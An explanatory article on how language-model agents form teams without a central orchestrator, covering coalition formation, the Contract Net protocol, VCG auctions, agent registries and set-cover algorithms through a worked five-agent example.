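# How AI agents form teams for a shared task without a central orchestrator

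## What it means to form a team without a central orchestrator

In computer science, an agent is a program that decides and acts for itself, and a multi-agent system is a group of agents that interact. In most recent work the agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Agents tend to specialise, so many tasks need more skills than any single agent has, and some process must settle which agents work together. A common solution is an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to all the others and collects their results. In other methods there is no permanent controller, and the agents themselves, or whichever agent happens to receive the task, choose the team.

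Researchers have studied such methods since the 1990s, mostly under the name "coalition formation". A coalition is a set of agents that join for one task and then disband; "team" means the same thing here. *Coalition Structure Generation*, a survey by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, adds that members coordinate with each other but not with outsiders, and that the organisation inside a coalition is usually flat. Many of the newer language-model teams have a boss, so flatness is best treated as typical of the older literature, not as part of the definition. A coalition structure divides all the agents into separate coalitions, and an agent working alone counts as a coalition of one.

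### Five agents and one task

Suppose a user gives agent A a task with three parts: find some information, write a program that uses it, and check the program. The task requires three capabilities (skills an agent may have): search, coding and checking. A can only search. Four other agents are on the same network. A can contact some of them directly and others only through an intermediary.

| Agent | Capabilities | Cost | Links away from A |
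|---|---|---|---|
| A | search | 1 | – |
| B | coding | 4 | 1 |
| C | checking | 4 | 1 |
| D | coding, checking | 5 | 2 |
| E | checking | 2 | 2 |

The cost can stand for a price or for the effort an agent puts into the task. *Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) measures effort in units such as a round of tool calls or a fixed number of reasoning tokens, the fragments of text a language model produces as it works.

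Yang and Zhu also supply the definition of a team that is able to do the job. A task lists its required capabilities and, for each one, how many agents must have it. A coalition covers the task if it includes the place where the task arose and has enough holders of every capability on the list. In the example the number is one each time, and only three covering teams have no superfluous member:

- A, B and C, at 1 + 4 + 4 = 9
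- A, B and E, at 1 + 4 + 2 = 7
- A and D, at 1 + 5 = 6

Eight more coalitions cover the task, but each includes at least one agent it doesn't need. The largest has all five agents and costs 16. A and D are therefore the minimum-cost team.

The cheapest team is not obviously the best. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) presents a system in which a large collective of agents assembles a small team for each task, and it distinguishes two ways of filling the list. A dedicated matching gives every capability its own agent (A, B and C, or A, B and E). A consolidated matching recruits as few agents as possible (A and D). Dedicated teams use more agents but can do more in parallel. They also have different agents write and check the program, an advantage over the team of A and D that the cost column doesn't show.

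PANDA tests whether an agent has a capability by comparing labels directly, or by scoring how close two descriptions are in meaning and accepting any score above a threshold. Both tests show only that the agent advertises a capability, such as checking, and not that it does it well.

To compare teams, the theory gives each coalition S a number, its value v(S). *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998) defines v(S) as the money S earns from outside for finishing tasks, minus the cost of the resources it uses. If A's task pays 10, then v is 4 for {A, D}, 3 for {A, B, E}, 1 for {A, B, C} and −6 for all five agents together. *Computational Coalition Formation*, a textbook chapter by Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, describes a cruder version called the simple game, in which a coalition has value 1 if it can complete the task and 0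 otherwise. The simple game is enough to show which coalitions could do the task, but it gives {A, D} the same value as all five agents.

The standard model assumes that a coalition's value, v(S), depends only on who is in S. Sandholm and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail when coalitions share resources, and language-model agents do share them. A PANDA agent may belong to several teams at once and queue their subtasks, so D's value to A depends on who else is already waiting for D. Belonging to several teams also violates the strict definition of a coalition structure, which allows each agent only one coalition.

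### Three decisions and who makes them

Forming a team and getting a result takes at least three decisions: who is on the team, who does which part, and who merges and checks the results. In the example, the division of labour among A, B and E seems automatic because each has one skill. Someone still has to pass A's findings to B in a usable form, decide whether E's objections warrant another round of work on the program, and declare it finished.

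The older literature splits the process differently. Rahwan and colleagues list three activities: forming the coalition structure, solving each coalition's joint problem, and dividing the reward. Dividing the work and merging the results are both part of the second activity. That was reasonable when the joint problem was a well-defined optimisation, but it leaves few terms for describing whether the agent that picked the team also directs it, which matters a good deal with language models. "Decentralised" can describe how a team is picked, how it is directed, or both, and papers do not always make clear which.

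A standing orchestrator is a single program that makes all three decisions for every task. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, describes the usual form, in which the orchestrator breaks the user's request into intermediate goals, assigns subtasks to specialised workers, monitors progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. In the example, it would be a sixth program directing the other five. It would have a complete list of their skills and costs, so it could pick A and D immediately.

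A temporary initiator is the agent at which a task arises. It recruits the others for that task only, and a different agent may do the recruiting for the next one. Yang and Zhu give the example of a small clinic that can digitise a patient's forms but cannot read the scans. The clinic recruits an imaging centre, a specialist hospital, an insurer and a telehealth provider, each running its own agents, and receives the finished output. In PANDA the initiator is called the "entrypoint". It searches its own registry, a partial list of other agents and what they can do. If the registry lacks an agent for any slot, the entrypoint broadcasts a request for the missing capabilities, which any agent it trusts may answer.

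The remaining possibility is to have no leader at all. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models language-model agents as players in a hedonic game, in which each agent's preferences over coalitions depend only on who its teammates would be. No agent recruits the others. If A, B and E end up together, it is because each prefers that team to any other available to it. A division of the agents into teams lasts only if it is stable, meaning that no agent wants to move.

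Many systems labelled "decentralised" belong with the temporary initiators. Laws and Nita-Rotaru write that PANDA's agents "self-organize" into teams, but one agent assembles each team. Yang and Zhu's "decentralized" algorithm runs outward from the node that has the task, and they call that node the leader when they apply the scheme to a language model choosing among tools. The system that Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) call fully decentralised in *AgentNet* fits less neatly. Control does pass between agents, because each has a router that decides whether to do a task, split it or forward it. But the algorithm starts by comparing the new task with every agent's abilities and giving it to the best match, which requires someone or something that can see every agent. The label isn't wrong in any of these cases, since no agent holds permanent control, but it covers less than a reader might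 assume.

PANDA helps separate the decision of how to pick a team from the decision of how to run it, because it uses one method for picking the team and offers three for running it. In a star, one member directs the others. In a chain, each member passes the work to the next. In a mesh, every member can talk to every other member.

| System | Who picks the team | Who divides the work | Who delivers the result |
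|---|---|---|---|
| Standing orchestrator | the orchestrator | the orchestrator | the orchestrator |
| Yang and Zhu's clinic | the clinic | the clinic, as part of its search for a team | the clinic |
| PANDA, star | the entrypoint | an orchestrator within the team | that same orchestrator |
| PANDA, chain | the entrypoint | a randomly chosen member drafts a plan, and later members may rewrite what remains | the last member |
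| PANDA, mesh | the entrypoint | members propose plans and vote | any member |
| Hedonic game | each agent, for itself | outside the game | outside the game |

As the star row shows, a decentralised system can pick a team without a permanent controller and then put that team under an orchestrator until the task ends.

### Why choosing is hard

A group of n agents can form 2^n − 1 possible coalitions, because each agent is either in or out and the empty coalition doesn't count. Three agents can form 7, the five agents in the example can form 31, and ten can form 1,023.

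The number of coalition structures grows much faster. Sandholm and colleagues give the rule for counting them, which is easiest to follow by adding one agent at a time. Three agents can be divided in 5 ways: all together, all apart, or with any one of the three left out. A fourth agent can join any existing coalition or stand alone. It has 2 options if the first three are together, 3 in each of the three cases where one is left out, and 4 if they are all apart, so four agents can be divided in 2 + 9 + 4 = 15 ways. These totals are the Bell numbers. The entry *Bell or exponential numbers* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives 52 for five agents, 115,975 for ten and about 1.38 billion for fifteen. In 1998, Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for listing every structure at roughly fifteen agents. Faster machines raise that limit only a little, because twenty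 agents already have about 52 trillion possible structures.

An initiator with a single task faces a smaller problem. Yang and Zhu say they want one coalition for one task, not a division of all the agents. That coalition must contain the initiator, so A has 16 candidates to consider in a network of five agents and 512 in a network of ten. The number still doubles with every agent added, and picking the cheapest team that covers the task is a form of set cover, a problem with no known fast exact method. The number of ways to divide all the agents matters when many tasks compete for the same agents at once.

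None of this would be difficult if bigger teams were always better, because every agent could simply join. Sandholm and colleagues argue that merging teams can hurt, even though a merged team could in principle do whatever its parts would have done separately. Members must communicate, the joint problem is harder to solve than the separate ones, and time may run out before a large team has coordinated. In a three-agent example from *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, a pair is worth 0.21, but adding a third agent lowers the value to 0.07. These figures come from an assumed formula, not a measurement, but they illustrate how an extra agent can destroy most of a team's value.

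Even calculating the coalition values takes a lot of work, and without a central authority the agents have to share it. If each agent evaluates every coalition it could belong to, ten agents perform 5,120 calculations to obtain 1,023 distinct values. Payne and Riley (2026), in *From Necklaces to Coalitions*, remove the duplication with a method in which each agent works out its share of the coalitions from its identifying number and the total number of agents, without exchanging messages. They also insist that an agent should evaluate only coalitions that include it. An agent has no reason to be careful about a team it will never join, and it may gain by misreporting that team's value. The method requires every agent to know how many agents there are, which can't be guaranteed in an open network where agents come and go. It also assumes that v(S) can be calculated. For language-model agents,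 the only sure way to learn how well A, B and E do a job together may be to let them do it.

### What an orchestrator costs and what it provides

The reasons for avoiding an orchestrator concern both ownership and engineering. Yang and colleagues say that companies, laboratories and government agencies will not hand their private data and proprietary knowledge to somebody else's controller, and Yang and Zhu say the same of hospitals and insurers. The engineering problem is that everything passes through the orchestrator, so it becomes a bottleneck as agents and tasks multiply, and if it fails everything stops. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), an analysis of failures in four kinds of system (research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval), traces their fragility mainly to the orchestrator, which loses track of long plans, and finds the workers' tools adequate. This is weaker support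 for removing the orchestrator than it looks, because the agents would still have to keep track of a long plan without one. The obvious drawback of having no orchestrator is that no agent sees the whole task. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review that classifies medical agents, says that a central controller can be a single point of failure but provides global consistency and clear points at which a person can intervene. It warns that working without one risks fragmented reasoning and missed contradictions. In the example, if A's search turns up an outdated figure, B builds it into the program, and E confirms that the program runs as B intended, the answer is wrong even though each agent did its part correctly.

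## Announcing a task, taking bids and paying the winners

An agent that needs help can ask for it publicly and choose among the replies. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) turned this idea into rules for computers that share work over a network, and many later recruiting schemes are variations on that protocol. Smith's test case was a simulated network of sensors and processors, spread over a large area, that had to keep a map of vehicle traffic up to date. No computer in the network had all the data or controlled the others.

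In Smith's protocol, whichever agent has a task acts as its manager, and the agent that does the work is the contractor. These roles last only as long as the contract, and an agent can manage one contract while working on another.

### From announcement to report

In the five-agent example, suppose A announces the coding and the checking as separate tasks. Each announcement includes a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. The conditions reduce the number of messages, because agents that don't meet them don't bid.

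An idle agent ranks the announcements and bids on the one that suits it best. The protocol lets each side apply its own criteria. In Smith's network, managers favored sensors of different types that were well spread out, while sensors favored the nearest manager. A bid is binding, so an agent that wins has to do the work.

The manager ranks bids as they arrive and can award the contract as soon as one is good enough. If the deadline passes without an acceptable bid, it can announce the task again. The contractor later sends a report with the result, or several interim reports. The manager can also cancel the contract.

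| Message | Who sends it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A, to four agents, for each of two tasks | 8 |
| Bid | B and D for coding; C, D and E for checking | 5 |
| Award | A, to B and to E | 2 |
| Report | B and E, to A | 2 |

That makes 17 messages, or 11 on a shared radio channel, where one broadcast reaches every agent. Smith assumed that any two computers could message each other, but D and E are two links away from A. If the nearer agents pass messages on, the 17 messages take 22 transmissions. In general, t tasks and n agents need at most 2tn messages, which is 400 for two tasks and a hundred agents. The message count grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the number of possible teams doubles with each added agent.

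Smith reduced the number of messages by not notifying losing bidders. In the example, this saves three messages, one to C and two to D.

A contractor can subcontract. B might split the coding into a database part and an interface part, announce both, and become the manager of whoever wins them. If A cancels B's contract, B's subcontracts end too. This creates a tree of contracts, so the Contract Net distributes control but keeps a hierarchy. In each contract, the manager picks the contractor, monitors it and processes its results. Smith thought the protocol best suited to problems that break into fairly independent pieces. Coding and checking are less independent than they look, since the checker needs the finished program and may send it back.

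If nobody bids on the checking, A can't tell whether every checker is busy, the conditions are too strict, or the agents prefer other work. Smith's solution lets A request an immediate reply of "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking". A can then wait and try again if everyone is busy, or relax the conditions if everyone is ineligible. When the whole network is overloaded, idle agents can instead advertise themselves, and managers choose among them.

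### Bidding on one job or on both

In the example, joining costs D 5 whether it does one job or both. If A awards the jobs separately, D has to bid 5 on each to be sure of covering its cost. B wins the coding with a bid of 4 and E wins the checking with a bid of 2. With A's own cost of 1, the team costs 7, although A and D could have done everything for 6. D cannot show in separate bids that a second job would add nothing to its cost.

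D could gamble by bidding 2.50 on each job. It would then beat B but lose to E, and receive 2.50 for coding that costs it 5. Auction theorists call this risk the exposure problem. Bids of 3.50 and 1.50 would win both jobs, but D would have to know B's and E's bids in advance.

Letting agents bid on bundles solves this. D bids 5 for coding and checking together, and A hires D because hiring B and E would cost 6. The whole team now costs 6, the minimum.

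Bundles make the auction much harder to run. When A awards each skill separately, it only has to find the lowest bid for each. With bundles, it has to find the cheapest set of bids that together cover every skill, which is the set-cover problem again. Bidders also have more possible bids to consider, because m skills form 2^m − 1 bundles, which is 3 for two skills and 1,023 for ten.

Language-model agents may need a model call to prepare each bid. *Agora* (2026), an auction system for such agents, makes one call for each pairing of a task with an eligible agent, to find out how confident the agent is. With ten tasks and a hundred eligible agents, that is 1,000 calls. One call for each agent and each possible bundle of tasks would be 102,300. An auctioneer can avoid most of these calls by accepting bids only on the few bundles that agents choose to name. In the example, only D's bundle matters.

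*Agora* also shows that the lowest price does not have to win. It weighs each agent's price and speed against its calibrated confidence, which has been corrected so that agents with a confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. A setting controls how much price and speed count. Under such a rule, A might well choose a team with a separate checker over the cheaper D.

### Refusals and broken promises

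A drawback of binding bids is that an agent with several bids outstanding may win more than one contract, in which case Smith's system queues them. Letting agents turn down awards would have required at least one more message each time. Smith does allow refusals when a manager skips the bidding and sends a contract straight to an agent it considers suitable.

In *Allocation Algorithms in Dynamic Negotiation-Based Coalition Formation*, Soh and Tsatsoulis (2002) expect refusals. The agent that starts a coalition knows what its neighbours can do but can only guess whether they will help. It ranks them by ability, by how past dealings went, and by how many requests are already passing between them. It then negotiates with several at once, and each can counter-offer or decline.

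If the initiator can run more negotiations than it has jobs, it uses what Soh and Tsatsoulis call a "worried" algorithm. It lines up backup candidates for jobs it has already assigned, and drops the backups once it has a satisfactory team. When an agent needs computing time from its neighbours, it asks for twice as much as it needs.

The example shows how much backups help. Suppose each agent accepts a request with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If A asks only D, it gets a team 80% of the time. If it also asks B and E, it fails only when D refuses and at least one of B and E refuses too, which happens about 7% of the time. Asking B and E takes two extra negotiations, and the team is slightly more expensive whenever A has to use them.

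Soh and Tsatsoulis built part of this model for radars that track a moving target. At least three radars must measure the target within two seconds, so an agent that spots it has to recruit quickly. Soh, in *A Negotiation-Based Coalition Formation Model for Agents with Incomplete Information*, reports a run with 150 attempts to form a team:

- 30 attempts produced a team.
- In 26 of those teams, all three members confirmed.
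- In 16 of the 26, all three members then did what they had agreed to do.

About one attempt in nine led to a complete joint measurement. In 86 of the 120 attempts that produced no team, a candidate refused to negotiate, usually because it had no free negotiating process or no free slot in its schedule. Jammed radio channels and busy negotiating processes caused 17 failures each. The run served to tune the system, so its rates aren't necessarily typical of negotiated teams.

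Ten confirmed teams fell apart even though their members had already agreed. An agent put a job into its schedule only after a negotiation ended, so it could promise two initiators to point its radar in different directions at the same moment. The second promise then overwrote the first. Reserving the time slot when the negotiation began would prevent this, but it would also block the slot during negotiations that failed.

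### Paying agents whose costs are private

Soh assumes that agents are honest and work for the common good, which is reasonable for radars with a single owner. When agents belong to different companies, each knows its own costs but A doesn't know them, and every agent has a reason to exaggerate.

Under the obvious rule, pay-as-bid, the winner receives what it asked for. If D bids its true cost of 5, it makes no profit. But A's best alternative is to hire B and E for 6, so D can bid 5.90 and still win. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes the general result that a rational agent overbids under this rule. Overbidding raises the price and can also give the job to a team that costs more. If D misjudges its rivals and bids 6.50, A hires B and E for 6, although D could have done the job for 5.

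A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, named after three economists whose papers appeared in 1961, 1971 and 1973, removes an agent's reason to exaggerate its costs. A chooses the cheapest team according to the bids, then pays each member what its absence would have cost everyone else. D's payment is the cost of the cheapest team without D, which is 7, minus the cost of the rest of the winning team, which is A's own 1, so D receives 6.

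| D's bid | Does D win? | D's profit under pay-as-bid | D's profit under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | −1 | 1 |
| 5 (its true cost) | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 5.90 | yes | 0.90 | 1 |
| 6.50 | no | 0 | 0 |

D's bid now affects only whether it wins, not how much it receives. D wants to win whenever the payment exceeds its cost, and bidding its true cost ensures this whatever the others do. If D's true cost were 6.50 and it bid 5, it would win the job but be paid only 6, losing 0.50.

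The auction format also affects how much A keeps. If A auctions the jobs separately and pays each winner the second-lowest bid, B receives 5 for the coding (D's bid) and E receives 4 for the checking (C's bid). A pays 9 for work that costs B and E a total of 6. If the task earns 10, as assumed earlier, A has nothing left after its own cost of 1. If A accepts bids for both jobs as a bundle, it pays D 6 and keeps 3.

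VCG requires extra computation. To calculate each winner's payment, A has to solve the selection problem again without that winner. In the general version described in *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026), N participants require N + 1 separate optimisations. If A saves time by solving them only approximately, bidding honestly may no longer be the best strategy, because a false bid can lead the search to a result the bidder prefers.

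The payments can also be large. If B's cost were 12, the best replacement for D would cost 14, and A would owe D 14 for a task that earns 10. A therefore has to announce a maximum price before bidding starts. Without D, B would be the only coder, and the rule could not set B's price.

The rule also doesn't stop agents from colluding against the buyer. Suppose D makes a deal with B, which is going to lose anyway. B raises its bid from 4 to 6, so the best replacement for D now costs 8, and A pays D 8 instead of 6. D and B split the extra 2.

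One agent can achieve something similar with fake identities. Suppose only D and a newcomer, F, are available, and F can do both jobs for 6. Under its own name, F loses to D's bid of 5. So F registers twice, bidding 1 for coding under one name and 1 for checking under the other, and together these bids beat D's. The rule pays each name D's bid of 5 minus the other name's bid of 1. F collects 8 for work that costs it 6, and D, which could have done it for 5, gets nothing. This is hard to prevent on a network where anyone can register an agent.

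VCG rewards agents for being honest about their costs, but not about their abilities. An agent that can't check programs may still bid to do so, and it is quite likely to win because doing little checking keeps its costs low. Paying only for verified results would help, but someone would then have to verify the checker's work.

The guarantee of honest bidding also covers only a single auction. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) studies workflows in which agents bid for each step in turn, and the winner of one step earns its revenue from the auction of the next. It relies on an earlier result that second-price bidding is truthful when agents consider only the immediate transaction. An agent that looks further ahead might accept a loss now to drive out a competitor.

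*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the same language model can report incompatible preferences under different prompts. The usual proof assumes that each agent has one fixed valuation to report honestly, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose valuation changes with the wording. The objection is strongest where bids express preferences. A coding agent's cost depends largely on token prices and the length of the job, which are facts rather than preferences, though the agent's estimate of the length may well change with the prompt. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tests language-model agents on tasks that include a sealed-bid VCG auction, which is a more direct way to find out how they bid.

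### How language-model agents advertise and outsource

Smith's announcements reached every computer in the network. An agent on the internet can't broadcast to every other agent, so most current systems resemble the reverse procedure, in which agents advertise themselves and wait. The main standard is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), more than 150 organisations support it. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

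Under A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a small file at a fixed address on its website. The card gives the agent's name, where to reach it and how to log in, and lists its skills, each with a description, tags and sample requests. Ghumare compares the sample requests to "product copy" because other agents read the skills when deciding where to send work. Whoever delegates a task sees only the card, the messages and files that come back, and the task's status, not the agent's model, tools or plans. The standard lets an agent refuse a task by giving it the status "rejected".

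A card, like the capability labels in PANDA, shows only what an agent advertises. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) finds that existing protocols, including A2A, do not adequately distinguish skills an agent reports from skills someone else has confirmed.

A2A covers delegation and reporting, roughly the second half of the Contract Net, so developers who want bidding have to add it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample code in which a manager sends an announcement with a ten-second deadline to every agent in a list of agent cards. Each agent replies with its estimated time, confidence and resource needs. If an agent can't be reached, the manager continues without its bid.

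Subcontracting is also difficult because a language-model contractor can use far more tokens than expected. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) adds explicit limits on resources and time to each contract, and requires that the budgets an agent gives its subcontractors stay within its own. If A gives B 10,000 tokens, B and all its subcontractors together can't use more than that. In tests on workflows that repeat a step until the result is good enough, these contracts cut token use by 90%.

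*COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for outsourcing among language-model agents. For each part of a task, the client agent compares the estimated cost of doing the work itself with a contractor's price plus the costs of sending data, checking the result, fitting it into the rest of the task, waiting, and the risk of failure. It scores suitable contractors on cost, reliability, speed and security instead of holding an auction, and outsources only if the best score and its confidence in that score are high enough. In about 10% of cases it ignores the scores and picks a contractor at random, to learn about contractors it would otherwise never try.

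Bhatt and colleagues report average savings of 41.8% over 239 simulated runs, none of which used language models. The simulation drew the agents' abilities, prices and delays from probability distributions, and assumed that contractors were reliable and honest about their skills. The results show that the decision rule saves money under those conditions, but give little evidence about whether real markets meet them.

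In a second test, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as contractors on 240 tasks, such as analysing financial documents, and the reported saving was 20.3%. With the random choices switched off, the saving was only 1.9%. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that this exploration is essential, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the run without exploration covered just 35 tasks of two types, against 240 tasks of four types. The results table also shows that the client outsourced 11.4% of tasks in the longer run, the same as the share of random choices. This suggests that the scoring method never chose to outsource and that every contractor was picked at random.

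The saving is hard to reconcile with the prices. Doing a task locally cost $0.00002, while the cheapest contractor charged $0.80, 40,000 times as much, so each outsourced task should have raised the total cost. The paper also mentions savings of up to 344.4% on single tasks, though nobody can save more than 100% of a cost. The 20.3% figure is therefore poor evidence that outsourcing saves money. Bhatt and colleagues call the dependence on random choice "a fundamental design flaw".

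### Is a registry a centre?

An agent can fetch another agent's Agent Card only if it knows where to look, so A can't fetch D's card if it has never heard of D. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares solutions to this problem, and a common one is a registry, a directory that agents can search. The 2025 A2A documentation lists the advantages of a curated registry: search by capability, control over who has access, and centralised management.

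A registry with one operator brings back some central control, because the operator decides which agents others can find through it. If the registry omits D, A will hire B and E at a cost of 7 and never learn that it could have paid 6. The operator could also influence thousands of teams by ranking its own agents first. The registry still isn't an orchestrator, since it doesn't pick teams, divide work or check results. If it fails, existing teams can finish their tasks, and agents can still recruit partners whose addresses they know.

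Registries differ in how much power they concentrate. Jimenez and colleagues describe the registry for the Model Context Protocol, a related standard that connects agents to tools, as a centralised catalogue. At the other extreme, AGNTCY (2026), an open-source project, describes a directory that routes queries through a distributed hash table. This is an index split among many computers, each of which stores one part and forwards queries about the rest. *COALESCE* proposes the same technique. Doubling the number of agents adds only about one step to a lookup, so the number of agents isn't an obstacle.

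A distributed index does not remove all central control. A hash table finds entries by exact key, such as an agent's identifier or a standard skill label. Finding "an agent that is good at checking financial software" means comparing descriptions by meaning and ranking the results, which gives whoever runs the ranking some of the influence of a central registry. Jimenez and colleagues say the main gaps include the lack of a standard for such searches and of a common way for registries to share entries. The *COALESCE* design keeps central registries as a fallback. An agent can depend less on any of these registries by keeping the cards of agents it has already worked with, much as PANDA's entrypoint keeps its own registry.

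## Finding the cheapest team that can do the task

Suppose A already knows every agent's skills and costs, so it doesn't need to ask for bids. It still has to find the cheapest team that has all the skills the task requires, which is the weighted set-cover problem. Each agent is a set of skills, weighted by the agent's cost, and the aim is to pick sets that together contain every required skill at the lowest total weight.

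Choosing the team is an optimisation problem. Let x_i be 1 if A hires agent i and 0 if not, and let c_i be that agent's cost. A minimises the sum of c_i · x_i, on the condition that for every required skill, the x_i of the agents that have it add up to at least 1. If the task needs two independent checkers, the sum for the checking skill must be at least 2.

### What NP-hardness rules out

Weighted set cover is NP-hard. No known method always finds the cheapest team in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This limit applies to the worst case, as the numbers of skills and agents both grow. If the task needs only a few skills, A can still find the cheapest team, even among thousands of agents.

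To do so, A goes through the agents one at a time and records the lowest cost so far for each combination of missing skills. Since A can search, it lacks only coding and checking:

| Agents considered so far | Cheapest coding | Cheapest checking | Cheapest way to get both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | – | – |
| B, C | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B, C, D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B, C, D, E | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Adding A's own cost of 1 gives 6, the cost of A and D. A doesn't have to list the teams, because it needs only one number for each combination of skills. With m missing skills and n agents, this takes about n · 2^m steps, or roughly a million for ten skills and a thousand agents. With forty skills there are over a trillion combinations, so the method is impractical. Most tasks users would give a handful of language-model agents probably need closer to ten skills than forty, so the search is rarely the obstacle.

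### The greedy rule

For longer lists of skills, a simple greedy rule is to keep adding the agent with the lowest cost per newly covered skill until the team has every required skill.

In the example, B and C each offer one missing skill for 4. D offers two for 5, or 2.50 per skill, and E offers one for 2. A hires E, which has the lowest price per skill. Only coding is then missing, so D's checking no longer counts and its price rises to 5 per new skill. A hires B for 4. The team of A, B and E costs 7, one more than the minimum. The greedy rule misses the cheapest team because hiring E raises D's price per new skill, and the rule never reconsiders a choice.

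In 1979 Vašek Chvátal proved that if no agent offers more than d of the missing skills, the greedy team costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times the minimum. This sum is the d-th harmonic number, and it grows about as fast as the logarithm of d. D offers two skills, so the factor here is 1.5. The cheapest team is D alone, at 5, so the greedy team can cost at most 7.50, and it costs 6.

The proof assigns each skill the price per new skill that A paid when it covered that skill, which was 2 for checking and 4 for coding. When A covered checking, D still offered two new skills at 2.50 each, so under the greedy rule A paid at most 2.50. When A covered coding, D still offered one new skill at 5, so A paid at most 5. The prices assigned to the two skills therefore total at most 7.50. The same argument works for every agent in the cheapest team, and adding up these limits gives the bound.

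The bound is tight. Suppose a task needs ten skills and one generalist offers all of them for 1.01. Ten specialists offer one skill each, at prices of 1/10, 1/9, 1/8 and so on up to 1. At every step the next specialist is slightly cheaper per new skill than the generalist, so the greedy rule hires all ten specialists and pays 2.93. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2013 that no fast method can guarantee substantially better than this logarithmic factor unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution. A can still improve on the greedy team with quick checks, such as looking for a single agent that covers everything missing, which would have found D.

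The greedy rule also works as a series of Contract Net rounds. A broadcasts the missing skills, hires the agent that bids the lowest price per skill, and repeats with the skills still missing. This takes at most as many rounds as there are missing skills at the start.

### Many tasks and many teams

The problem so far has had one task and one initiator. *Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1995) addresses a larger problem, in which a population of agents must assign a group to each of a set of tasks. *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (Shehory and Kraus, 1998) develops the algorithm further. The algorithm is again a greedy set-cover method, but the elements are now the agents and the sets are the possible teams.

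The version in which each agent may join only one team works like this:

1. The agents agree on a maximum team size, k. Every group of at most k agents is a candidate.
2. The agents divide the candidates among themselves, so that each evaluates a share.
3. For each candidate in its share, an agent adds up the members' capabilities, finds the task that suits the team best, and calculates the cost.
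4. Each agent announces its best candidate, meaning the one with the lowest cost per member.
5. All the agents adopt the best of the announced candidates. Its members and its task drop out, and the remaining agents go back to step 3 until they run out of tasks or usable teams.

No agent is in charge, because all the agents hear the same announcements and agree on which one is best. With 40 agents, a round of announcements takes 1,560 messages if each agent has to message every other agent separately.

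The same five agents can form teams of at most two. Task 1 needs search and checking, and task 2 needs coding and a check by a different agent. The cheapest candidate is A and E on task 1, at a cost of 3, so that team forms in the first round. This leaves B, C and D for task 2, and the cheapest pair among them is B and C, at 8. The total is 11, and no other pair of separate teams could do both tasks for less.

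Suppose that task 2 involves confidential data and only E has permission to check it. The algorithm still pairs A with E in the first round, because that is the cheapest candidate. Nobody can then check task 2, so it stays undone. Pairing A with C and B with E would have finished both tasks, also for 11.

### What the size cap buys

Forty agents can form about 1.1 trillion different teams. Rahwan and Jennings (2007), in *An algorithm for distributing coalitional value calculations among cooperating agents*, calculate that just storing the list would take 5,120 gigabytes. If teams can have at most three members, only 10,700 are possible: 40 single agents, 780 pairs and 9,880 trios.

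| Largest team allowed | Candidates among 40 agents | Bound on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,700 | 1.83 times the minimum |
| 5 | 760,098 | 2.28 times |
| 10 | about 1.2 billion | 2.93 times |
| no limit | about 1.1 trillion | 4.28 times |

For a fixed cap k, the number of candidate teams grows roughly as n^k, and checking each against m tasks takes on the order of n^k · m steps. This is manageable for a cap of three but quickly becomes impractical as the cap rises. Even with a cap of three, if judging each candidate took one language model call, choosing among 40 agents would take 10,700 calls before the team could start work.

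The bound in the last column is again the harmonic number, with the sum stopping at 1/k because a team of at most k agents covers at most k elements. The bound applies directly if agents may belong to several teams. If they may not, an early choice can break up a team that the best solution uses, as happened to B and E. The proof then also has to assume that the remaining members of a broken team can still be used as a team, at no more than the full team's cost.

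Rahwan and Jennings point out a second limitation, which is that the bound compares the result only with the best solution that respects the cap on team size. If D left the network, no team of two could do A's original task, and a cap of two would leave it undone however well the algorithm performed. An uncapped solution could be better by any amount. Sandholm and colleagues proved that any method must examine exponentially many coalition structures before it can guarantee anything about the best one, so the problem isn't specific to this algorithm. Each possible team has to appear in at least one of the structures examined, because a team left out could be worth any amount.

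### Sharing out the evaluation

In Shehory and Kraus's scheme, the agents negotiate over who evaluates which candidate teams. Rahwan and Jennings tested this with 25 agents and found that the agents repeated 383 million calculations and sent over a gigabyte of messages. If each agent had simply evaluated every team it could belong to, they would have repeated about 386 million, so the negotiation removed less than 1% of the duplication. The test counted teams of every size, and a tight cap on team size would make all of these numbers far smaller.

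In Rahwan and Jennings's method, agents calculate which teams to evaluate instead of negotiating over them. Like Payne and Riley's later method, it needs no messages and repeats no calculations. All the agents list the teams of each size in the same order, and each takes the part of the list that matches its number. Five agents have ten possible pairs, so each takes two. The list of pairs starts with {D, E} and {C, E}, which go to A, agent number one. Each agent holds only one team in memory at a time. With 40 agents and at most three per team, each agent evaluates 267 or 268 teams.

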